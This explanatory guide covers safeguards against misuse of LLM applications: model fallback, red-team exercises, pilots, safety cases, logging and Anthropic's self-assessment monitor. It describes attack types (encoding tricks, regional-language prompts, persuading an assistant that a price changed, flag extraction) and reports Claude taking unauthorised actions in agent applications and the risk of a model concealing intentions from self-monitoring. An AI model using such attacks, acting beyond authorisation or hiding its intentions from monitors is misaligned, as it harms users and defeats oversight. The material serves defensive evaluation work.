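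Among players with female avatars, violations were 22% lower than in the control group for the first two weeks, and 11% to 16% lower in each later period up to 12 weeks. The message had no significant effect on players with male avatars. Women who received the message a second time still broke the rules less often for four weeks, but a third message had no significant effect. False alarms probably did little harm, since Takano and colleagues found no effect on the number of days people used the app, although women in the group that got the messages chatted slightly less at night, when violations tend to occur.

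The violations in this study can include acts by victims, since a child who sends a photo to a predator also breaks the rules. Takano and colleagues suspect that the message worked on potential victims and not on likely offenders. The study counts only the violations that moderators caught. These findings suggest that a warning is mild enough for the shop to show on weak evidence and may stop someone acting carelessly, but they give little reason to let the email go out after the warning.

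### Switching to a less capable model

Anthropic uses model switching, or fallback, for its Claude Fable models, which are strong enough in biology and cybersecurity to help with serious attacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the process has several steps:

1. Classifiers check every request, together with everything else that the model reads, such as files and search results.
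2. If a classifier flags the request, an older or less capable Opus model answers it in the same conversation.
3. A notice informs the user of the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can edit the request. Some requests, including attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, have no fallback.

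Under the cost rule, this design lets Anthropic use a far more sensitive classifier than it could with refusals, because an honest user still gets an answer and C is therefore much lower. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Anthropic considers the model unusable for professional biology research without special access.

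The 85% figure measures the reduced burden on honest users. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no recall figure and does not estimate how much less a malicious user can achieve with the weaker model.

Developers who use Fable through an API have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic advises them to do so because it prioritized robustness when tuning the checks and expects the checks to stop some harmless technical work. Without a fallback, the application receives a code indicating that the model has stopped, and it needs a suitable message to show the customer.

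### Ending sessions and restricting accounts

According to Mishra and colleagues, production systems already often end a session after repeated violations. They suggest that an alarm from their detector could also trigger a warning, extra friction, an entry in an audit log or a stricter policy, but they tested only the detector. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end chats with persistently abusive users as a last resort, partly out of concern for the models' welfare. The user could start a new chat immediately, so ending the chat does little to stop someone who wants to try again.

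Accounts let the developer track a user's behaviour across sessions. Goh and colleagues recommend matching the consequence to the severity of the misuse. Discriminatory language might lead to a warning, and outright hate speech to an immediate ban. They also think requiring a login makes attacks less likely. Anthropic is working to include signals of an account's trustworthiness in its decisions, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It also runs verification programmes through which security and life-science organisations can apply for looser restrictions. None of these sources measures whether bans, logins or closed sessions reduce misuse, or how many banned users return under another name.

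Part of the benefit comes from limiting the number of attempts. If each of a scammer's attempts has a 5% chance of getting through, the scammer succeeds 14% of the time when the shop withdraws the gift-message tool after three held messages, compared with 64% over 20 attempts. The shop has to count held messages per account, because a customer could reset a per-chat count by opening a new chat. Once a member of staff has confirmed a scam, the shop might then suspend gift messages on the account but leave the order lookup available, so that a customer wrongly judged to be a scammer can still look up the order they have paid for.

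### Whether to explain a block

If an application explains why it blocked a message, an honest customer can reword the message or appeal, but a scammer can use the explanation to find out where the limit is. Anthropic advises Fable users that editing the message before trying again often helps, which is useful to both.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic briefly had Fable 5 give less effective answers to certain requests for help with building advanced LLMs, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible in June 2026 and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

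The small percentage of users affected was a poor defence of hiding the safeguard. If a model may secretly give worse answers, every user who gets a bad answer has to wonder whether it was deliberate, including the great majority whom the safeguard never affected. Users who are affected can't appeal, because they don't know the safeguard was applied.

Secrecy also hides less than it seems to, because a scammer can send the gift message to a second inbox of their own and see whether it arrives. An explanation can speed up the scammer's search for wording that passes if it gives details such as the words that triggered the alarm, or the score and threshold, which show how close the message came to passing. The shop can leave out these details and still explain the problem and offer a way forward: "We haven't sent this message because it seems to ask for a payment. You can send it without the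 request, or ask our staff to check it."

A persistent attacker can still learn from repeated blocks, so the developer should also deter repeated attempts. The limit of three held messages does this. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. This is a reasonable precaution, but some honest users will still pay for an answer they did not get.

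Appeals can help improve safeguards as well as make them fairer. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. The shop could do the same, as long as it doesn't treat the number of successful appeals as the number of false alarms. Many honest customers will send the greeting from their own email account instead of appealing, and a few scammers will appeal with a convincing story.

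## Red-team exercises and pilots of the complete application

The shop's assistant now has fixed rules, a policy reader that checks each gift message, a hold on suspicious emails and a limit of three held messages. Each of these can pass its own tests while the assistant as a whole still sends the scam.

### Why good components can fail together

Safeguards often fail on the same cases. Suppose the model agrees to write a scam in 10% of attempts and the policy reader misses 10% of scams. If the two errors were independent, only 1% of attempts would get past both. But both are language models, so both may miss a scam worded as a polite message about a delivery charge. If the reader misses 40% of the scams that the model agrees to write, 4% of attempts get through.

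The code that connects the components can fail too. If a customer can edit a message after the policy reader has approved it, the shop may send an email that the reader never checked. If the reader is overloaded and returns no verdict, the application may send the email anyway. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a simulated application with a weakness of this kind. The application checked file requests as the user had typed them, but the operating system interpreted them differently, so a request that passed the check could open a forbidden file.

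Adding a component can also change how the model behaves. Goh and colleagues cite research in which connecting language models to a document search made them less safe. Other weaknesses are outside the model, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI video service that used an outdated version of a standard video program, through which an attacker could reach internal systems.

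### Five steps from a dry run to wider release

A developer can try the complete application in steps, so that an early failure affects few people. The plan below is one reasonable order for the gift message, with invented numbers:

| Step | Entry condition | Measure | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The test record is complete, and test emails can reach only the testers' mailbox | Whether two testers reach the same verdict on ten sessions | An email leaves the sandbox, or the testers disagree |
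| Red teaming | The fixed scripts meet their pass mark | Different routes to a delivered scam, and the time each took to find | A scam arrives; the developer fixes the route and reruns every script |
| Silent running | No known route still works | Honest messages that the detector would have held, and scams it missed | It flags more than 2% of honest messages |
| Small group | Silent running has covered 2,000 messages | Honest messages held, waiting time and complaints | A scam reaches a recipient, or held emails wait more than an hour |
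| Wider release | Four weeks without a stop | The same measures, at 25% and then 100% of customers | The same, with an automatic return to the small group |

The dry run checks the test method itself. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that small differences in method could have a large effect on the results of a joint exercise run by institutes from several countries. The shop's testers should also cause failures on purpose. They can switch off the policy reader and check that the application holds the email, or force the policy reader to flag a harmless greeting and check that the assistant doesn't claim to have sent the greeting.

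In silent running, the detector classifies real traffic and records its verdicts, but the application doesn't act on them. This is dangerous for the gift message, because a scam that the detector flags would still go out. The shop therefore needs another safeguard during silent running, such as staff who read every message before it is sent, without seeing the detector's verdict. Reading 2,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours. Because staff review the messages that the detector passed as well as those it flagged, the shop can count both misses and false alarms.

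The pilot can count misses only if somebody attempts a scam, though. If one message in 10,000 is a scam, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 messages contain none. The shop would then have a good estimate of its false-positive rate but no information about recall. Testers can roughly estimate recall by adding a few scams of their own to the traffic, addressed to their own mailbox.

Silent running also can't show how customers react when the shop holds a message, because it never holds one on the detector's verdict. The shop has to test that with the small group, which it should choose at random, perhaps 5% of accounts. Volunteers would probably be more patient with delays than other customers, and less likely to include a scammer.

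*Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the outside testing firm Resaro, describes how Singapore Airlines followed part of this order with a search assistant for its website. The airline first tested the assistant internally over several rounds, using questions from its own departments, and improved it. Resaro then tested it with 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them entirely synthetic. It scored the final answers, then tested the document search and answer writing separately to find where errors came from.

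This is a sensible way to test accuracy, but the exercise provides little evidence about misuse. Resaro left out adversarial questions because the application's guardrails already dealt with them, but red teaming is supposed to test whether guardrails do that.

### The Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026

In January 2026, IMDA brought more than 80 people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to Singapore to attack seven simulated applications. Participants included AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists. The applications, which included a vending-machine assistant that could make purchases, a coding tool and an invoice processor, ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters each. Participants spent half of the three-hour exercise working in English and half in a language of their own country.

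IMDA used a capture-the-flag format. Each application concealed a string of characters, the flag, which was different for every participant. Participants who got the application to leak the flag could submit it for points. A flag was worth up to 450, 475 or 500 points, depending on difficulty. The first person to find it got the full amount, and later finders got less.

The format avoids most of the problems with judges because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. But the scoring rewards speed and gives no points for a second route to the same flag, even though a developer would want to know about both routes. The shop can use only part of the idea, because someone still has to decide whether a delivered email is a scam.

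Everyone found at least one flag in each language, and only six people found all of them. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting poor recognition of intent in a language or dialect | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Changing how the text is written or encoded | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using authority, politeness or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
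| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that applications were more vulnerable to most types of attack in regional languages. The evidence is strong for attacks that changed the writing or encoding, which succeeded more than twice as often in those languages. The difference was only one percentage point for requests presented as part of another task, and attacks that used authority or custom succeeded less often in the regional languages. The same people attacked the same seven applications in both parts of the exercise, so what they learned in one part could have helped them in the other.

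The success rate per attempt can also understate risk. One participant needed 58 attempts to extract data in English, a success rate of under 2%, but the application still leaked the data.

That participant's first attempt in Khmer worked. The comparison with English concerns one person, and IMDA has given two accounts of it. According to an earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the participant needed a logical argument in English but only a simple question in Khmer. According to the full report, the participant used the same simple question in both languages.

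IMDA also found that the same question could produce a leak one time and a harmless answer another time. In the example it printed, the hidden flag changed between the two conversations, and IMDA suspects that the unfamiliar characters in the new flag made the model less able to protect it. The example has only one conversation for each flag, so the difference could equally be due to chance.

None of these percentages estimates how often a real shop's assistant would leak data, because IMDA built the applications to be breakable, and the easiest had no meaningful safeguards. The vending machine is still a useful warning, because participants could persuade its assistant that a price had changed, even though the purchase tool worked properly and the assistant had permission to use it. The shop's refund ceiling is safe from this because it is in the payment code. The gift message has no such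 protection, so the shop should red-team it in each language its customers use.

### What a successful attack tells a developer

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways of causing it. They found that simple methods often worked as well as computationally heavy attacks, and sometimes better. The best attacks usually combined weaknesses in several parts of a product.

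In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software and got it to carry out a spoken scam from start to finish. This showed that someone could build such a system from existing tools. The operation did not measure how many people would fall for the scam or how many criminals would attempt it.

Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it can't by itself show how often the failure will happen in real use. If a scam email arrives in the testers' mailbox, the assistant can send one, no matter how many other sessions are clean. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after finding a prompt that works, a team may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to work again. Repeating prompts helps with part of this problem. When their team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, which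 gives a rate for those prompts. The rate over a month of real use also depends on what customers type, which testers can't learn from their own attempts.

The number of failures found in a red-team exercise doesn't show how often an application fails, because it depends on how many people take part and how they group their findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day event in Virginia at which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. Eighty researchers might have found 200, and broader categories might have reduced the original 139 to 50.

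Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark compares several models on the same known problems, while red teaming takes more human work but can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark includes. They use automation to try more attacks, but want people to choose the targets and judge specialised or culturally sensitive answers.

Ordinary quality checks do not replace red-team exercises. Doctor, Herring and Gorman, of the AI company Scale, describe a two-week red-team exercise on a health chatbot that a large pharmaceutical company had already released. The chatbot gave wrong or inappropriate answers to legitimate health questions and also failed in ways unrelated to its purpose. Scale sells such exercises and published no counts, so this is weak evidence of how common the failures are. Still, it is plausible that quality checks miss such failures because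 they test whether a chatbot correctly answers the expected questions, while hostile users ask other questions.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The criticism is fair when a company announces that it has red-teamed a product without saying who attacked it, for how long, or what it fixed afterwards. Microsoft follows a better practice, the break-fix cycle, in which a team attacks, the developer repairs, and the team attacks again. The cycle is meant to make an attack cost more than it earns, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect it to produce a perfectly safe product. Raising the cost enough is hard when an attack takes one evening and a successful scam brings in $200.

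### Pilots on working applications

GovTech Singapore tested two public chatbots shortly before their release, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 modified ones. Goh and colleagues sent the prompts through a single connection to each complete chatbot, so they tested its instructions and filters as well as the model. They wanted only a rough idea of how well the chatbots would resist simple attacks by an average or fairly knowledgeable user.

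They published their method and list of risks. They reported that the two chatbots answered quite differently, that one LLM judge could detect refusals in both, and that the tests revealed risks early enough for the teams to deal with them. They did not publish safety scores, describe the failures, or show how much the chatbots improved or whether the 33,600 modified prompts found anything that the basic ones had missed. Another agency can use this work to learn how to organise a pilot, but not to judge how safe the chatbots were.

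GovTech left multi-turn conversations for later, along with other languages, images and automated red teaming. Multi-turn testing matters for single-session misuse because separate prompts can't show whether an assistant that refuses once will give in on the fourth request. At the shop, separate prompts also wouldn't test how the policy reader uses earlier turns or the limit of three held messages.

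The Global AI Assurance Pilot covered a wider range of products. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched it in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that used AI applications with 16 testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, every application had to be live or on its way to release, and an outside organisation had to test the application itself, not just its model.

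The organisations' main concerns were accuracy, compliance with rules for their particular use, and content safety, rather than misuse. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and most had a person checking or approving the work. The organisations rarely used ready-made test sets, because these seldom fitted the application. The AI Verify Foundation recommends inspecting the intermediate steps as well as the output, and considers this necessary for applications that take actions. For the gift message, a tester would check the proposed tool call, the policy reader's verdict and the mailbox, as well as the reply in the chat.

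The pilot's closest case to the shop is Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot from the company Fourtitude.ai. It answers questions about matters such as opening hours and bills, using Anthropic's Claude, a company knowledge base and a commercial filter. Fourtitude.ai worried that a model trained abroad might mishandle race, religion and culture in Malaysia, where both law and custom restrict what people may say. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes how the testing firm AIDX proceeded:

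1. Fourtitude.ai supplied 68 prompts on 34 sensitive topics: 11 racial, 10 religious, 9 cultural and 4 on general safety.
2. AIDX applied ten attack methods to them, which gave 680 adversarial prompts.
3. Its software sent the prompts to the complete chatbot and scored the answers.
4. Experts reviewed only the high-risk answers with low safety scores.

The process took about three weeks, including 11 days that AIDX spent on the listed tasks. The main test took one day, while the initial discussions and getting the connection to work took three days, so a developer who plans only for the test will underestimate the work.

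Using the client's prompts made the tests more relevant and saved preparation time, but the tests therefore began with topics the client already had in mind. The expert review could correct false alarms but could not catch harmful answers that the software had scored as safe.

AIDX ran the same prompts on the underlying model and reports that the complete chatbot was safer, but the published chart of results is deliberately disguised, so readers can't tell by how much. The case study also reports that a successful defence was hard to define, because some refusals were correct and others only made the chatbot less useful. A set of benign twins (harmless prompts that closely resemble the attacks) would have helped to tell them apart.

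### Comparing prepared prompts, red teamers and ordinary users

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes a NIST pilot that combined three ways of testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, which made the red teaming much safer.

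In model testing, NIST sent each application a short list of prepared prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it for its ordinary purpose. According to NIST, field testing can show what content users actually encounter, how often they encounter it, and who is better or worse off as a result.

Under the rules, a television assistant failed if it revealed a spoiler or withheld harmless information, and red teamers could try to cause either failure. The shop would benefit from counting both wrongly held birthday greetings and delivered scams as failures in the same exercise.

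NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Each application looked worst in a different kind of test, so a developer who ran only one kind might have drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, a developer who used only the prepared prompts would have been alarmed about the meal planner but not the trip planner.

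The three methods also differ in ways other than who typed the messages. Model testing used only three prompts for television, five for trips and eight for meals, so one bad answer had a large effect. The scores for the other two methods combine trained annotators' judgements with the testers' own questionnaires. The television assistant's poor result in field testing came largely from dissatisfied users, who gave it a risk score of 5.00, while the annotators gave it 3.58. On the annotators' scores alone, red teaming produced slightly higher risk scores than field testing for all three applications. The scores measure whether an application did its job properly, not how well it resisted misuse.

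Even spoilers were hard to judge consistently. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators were undecided in 111 (15%).

A field test can estimate how often ordinary people run into a problem, which red teaming can't do. For the shop, the most useful result would be the false-positive rate. A field test will probably underestimate misuse, because people who sign up for a government institute's meal-planning test have little reason to attack the application. The shop's small group has the same weakness, so a month without scams may mean that the detector deters scammers or that the group contained none.

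### Turning test results into a case for release

At some point the developer has to decide whether all this evidence is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, written for companies that build the most capable models. Applied to the gift message, they might look like this:

1. State the requirement, including who the attacker is. No customer with an ordinary account can use the assistant to send a payment scam to a third party.
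2. List the safeguards. Some limit what a user can do, such as the policy reader. Others limit who gets access, such as the login, or keep the safeguards effective, such as a procedure for updating the policy when a new pretext appears.
3. Gather evidence, and have outsiders collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify release, and show the reasoning to others who can criticise it.

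The result can be presented as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the British Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An argument that the gift message is safe in the shop's chat would therefore not cover the same assistant on a public social network.

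Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for a hypothetical developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the safeguarded model does not raise the risk above a stated limit. To support it, the developer has red teamers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and records how long they need for each number of successes. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would give up, using the formula

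R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The added risk from the model is R with the safeguarded model minus R without any model.

The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, the safeguards stop three-quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have reached that chance of success.

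The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any problem within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues assumed that somebody published a method that defeated every safeguard. The risk took three months to pass the limit, so a correction within one month would come in time.

This reasoning fits the gift message badly. The attacker needs only one email rather than 60 answers, and few people who want to cheat a relative will give up because the policy reader makes them spend 20 minutes rewording. A repair within a month also comes too late if the harm is complete in an evening. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of argument is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open question.

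The shop can use a simpler calculation. If 20 customers a month try the scam, each has a 14% chance of succeeding before the shop withdraws the tool, and each success costs the recipient $200, the expected loss is 20 × 0.14 × $200 = $560 a month. The shop can roughly estimate the 14% by red teaming, but it can't find out the number of attempts before release, so it should check whether its decision would change if the true number were 2 or 200 instead of 20.

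### Whether testers try as hard as attackers

The most serious objection to the safety case concerns the time that red teamers need. It is useful only if real attackers would need at least as long. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure this by giving testers every advantage:

- The developer hires people with proven skill at getting past safeguards, and also pays members of the public who succeed.
- Contractors earn a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.
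- Testers hold no shares in the company, so they don't profit from a quick release.
- They may use anything available to an attacker, including methods for sale on black markets.
- They can attempt the requests in any order and learn how well each answer scored.

These measures probably make the average tester more capable than the average amateur. But a released product has far more users than any red team has members, and only one user has to find and publish an attack method. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the tests after release and letting testers search the internet for new methods. This works for attacks that take weeks to carry out, but may be too slow for those that take an evening.

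Testers and attackers also know different things. A nephew who wants to cheat his aunt may not know the many ways a professional tester might disguise a request, but he knows her late husband's name and which grandchild is travelling in Spain. A gift message with those details could look like an ordinary family note to the policy reader, and a tester who invents a recipient would probably not think of it.

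The objection therefore weakens any estimate of how long attackers will need or how many will give up, but it matters much less for the individual routes that testers discover. If a tester gets a scam into the sandbox mailbox, that route exists even if the tester was more or less patient than a real scammer.

To test the gift message, the shop should hire a few professionals and recruit ordinary customers, give them one evening, and pay them for each new route they find. It can ask them to write to someone they know well, using real family details. The sandbox delivers every message to the testers instead of that person.

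## Records from deployed systems

After release, the shop no longer chooses who tries the scam or how. Suppose a woman forwards an email sent from the shop's address, telling her that her grandson's present was stuck in customs and that she should call a number. The shop can find out how the scam got past the policy reader only if the application recorded the session.

### What the application has to log

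| What to log | For the gift message | What staff can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Dated versions of the model, system prompt, policy, detector and threshold | Whether the weakness still exists |
| Messages | The customer's text as typed, and the assistant's replies | How the customer got the assistant to write the email |
| Retrieved data | The order records that the assistant read | Whether the scam quoted a genuine order |
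| Tool calls | Recipient, final text, time and result of each call | What actually left the shop |
| Detector scores | Every score and verdict, including passes and timeouts | Whether the policy reader misjudged the email or never saw it |
| Responses | Whether the application sent, held or released the email | Whether the hold worked |

Logging what the detector passes matters more here than logging its alarms, because any scam that reaches a recipient is one that the detector passed or never checked. The email should also carry a reference number, so that staff can go straight from a complaint to the session.

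In their position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues take endpoint detection and response as their model. In ordinary software, teams with this job watch a company's deployed systems continuously and step in when something fails. Zhang and colleagues want developers of LLM applications to do the same, and to treat attacks as a normal condition of running the product. They list 14 kinds of threat, including misuse, and aim to match each route of attack with something worth recording. For retrieved documents, the records include the source, the search rank and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text that reveals later tampering. For user messages, they include the number of invisible characters and the ratio of tokens to characters, because disguised words tend to break into many small tokens.

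The paper acknowledges that the comparison with ordinary software is limited, because conventional faults usually have explicit symptoms, whereas an LLM's failures depend on context. A security team can search every laptop for a known malicious file, but the shop's log of the customs email would show a logged-in customer, a permitted tool and a valid address. Nobody would notice anything wrong without reading the text.

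Logging also has to keep working when a safeguard is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both blocking and logging. To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period, which was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

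### Privacy and retention

Those transcripts also create a privacy risk. The shop's log holds home addresses, family messages and the email addresses of recipients who never used the assistant. Nearly all of this information concerns people who did nothing wrong, and a thief or a nosy employee could read it.

Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5 so that it could connect misuse across sessions and accounts. The technology news site The Stack refers to business customers "put off" by the rule.

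Developers have less reason to keep data for long when misuse happens within a single session. The detector needs only the current session, and staff need the record only until a victim has had time to complain. The shop could keep the full text for 30 days, then delete it unless somebody has opened a case, and keep the versions, scores and a hash of each sent email for a year. If a recipient complains after three months, she probably still has the email, and staff can use the hash to confirm that the shop sent that exact text. But they can no longer see how the customer got the assistant to write it. The shop should also log which employees open a transcript, since they too can misuse what they read.

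### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of misuse detection in a deployed product. Since June, Anthropic's system has followed Claude's replies to users with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds one sentence of explanation. Users can't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

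Self-assessment needs little extra computation because it reuses Claude's KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token Claude has already processed. It adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. A separate classifier doesn't have this cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, often with a long set of safety rules. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment increases computation by under 2% on real traffic, while some separate safety models take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

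Claude learned the safety rules in two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the rules to write example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic trained Claude only on these assessments, not on the users' harmful requests or the replies. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for the correct format, verdict, category, subcategory and record of refusal, and for a priority score close to the stronger model's.

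On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. 凤凰网 also reports a test on models of four sizes, in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96% at the same false-positive rate. A developer with a small model therefore can't expect Anthropic's results from the same method.

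In another reported test, which is more relevant to the gift message, Anthropic removed all the examples of financial fraud from the training data, and the model still caught at least 80% of the fraud. This suggests that it was using its general understanding of fraud and had not just memorised examples.

Self-assessment also found misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 gives these examples:

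- Over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse came from a single API customer. Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
- A group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams that begin with a false online relationship. Anthropic stopped it in September.
- Some users were trying to extract Claude's internal reasoning to train other models.
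- In some agent applications, Claude itself had taken actions that the user had not authorised.

The first two involve large volumes, which suits how Anthropic uses the flags. Each night, a program groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags in a day go to the safety team. A customer who sends one scam email would produce one flag, and it would come hours too late to protect the recipient.

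Blocking immediately on the assessment would remove the delay, but in Anthropic's tests it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording triggered a block and try another. Background monitoring doesn't reveal this, but the shop can't rely on it because it has to stop the email before it leaves. Its limit of three held messages does restrict how much a customer can learn from the blocks.

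### Why agreement is not recall

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that 1,000 conversations contain real misuse and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 546. What it does with the other 300 is unknown:

| Share of the other 300 that self-assessment catches | Total caught | True recall |
|---|---|---|
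| 10% | 576 | 58% |
| 78% | 780 | 78% |

Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model's examples, and 凤凰网 notes that it will inherit that model's blind spots. Comparing Claude's self-assessments with a stronger classifier's results can also understate their accuracy, because when Claude flags real misuse that the classifier missed, the flag counts as a false alarm.

To measure recall, people would have to label a random sample that includes conversations neither system flagged. This takes a lot of labeling when misuse is rare, because even a large sample will contain few cases. The new discoveries show that self-assessment finds some misuse that Anthropic's other tools miss, but they don't measure how much all of the tools together still miss.

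### Whether a deceived model can judge itself

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the method relies on the model that has just answered to report on itself. If a user has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is harmless, the user's argument is still in the context when Claude assesses the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the argument may not work on it. O'Shei calls self-assessment a "circular dependency" and adds that companies relying on it have no independent check.

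A future model that has learned to hide its intentions in its answers could also hide them in its self-assessments. Self-assessment did record some of Claude's unauthorised actions, but it can't show whether there were others that Claude didn't report.

Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer among Anthropic's defences. This is reasonable as long as the other layers fail in different ways. O'Shei expects companies to combine it with fixed controls that the model can't override. The shop's $200 refund ceiling is such a control. A second LLM that reads the same persuasive story is a weaker control, because the story could mislead it too.

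Answering a request and assessing it are different tasks, which also weakens the objection. A model may reasonably answer an ambiguous question and still mark the conversation for review. It may also recognise in the fifth turn what it missed in the second. But where the harm depends on a false claim, such as one about a parcel that doesn't exist, neither the model nor an outside classifier can check the claim from the conversation alone.

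### Long campaigns and single sessions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the harm in the report's cyber cases took far longer than one conversation. In the longest account, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The group spent several days on the vision system of a single drone. Other cases concern suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding a ransom.

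The activities differ a great deal in how long they took:

| Activity | Time | Could it fit into one session? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against more than 20 organisations | Several days for one drone system alone | No |
| Attacks on other organisations with a stolen AI access key | About three weeks | No |
| Copying over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems | About 34 hours | Only with an agent that runs for more than a day |
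| Going from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About three hours | Yes, with an agent |
| Sending one phishing email | Not given | Yes, if the application can send email |

The last column is an inference from the times, because Anthropic doesn't divide the operations into sessions. The column matters for the choice of response because a flag that staff read the next morning can still prevent most of the harm from a campaign of several weeks, but can only help with the aftermath of a three-hour break-in or a single email.

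Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". The contents list gives 37 pages to cyber operations and four to scams and fraud, but these page counts don't measure how often each occurred. An ordinary case, such as someone using a chatbot to write one scam email to a relative, would be left out however common such cases were.

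### When misuse spans several sessions

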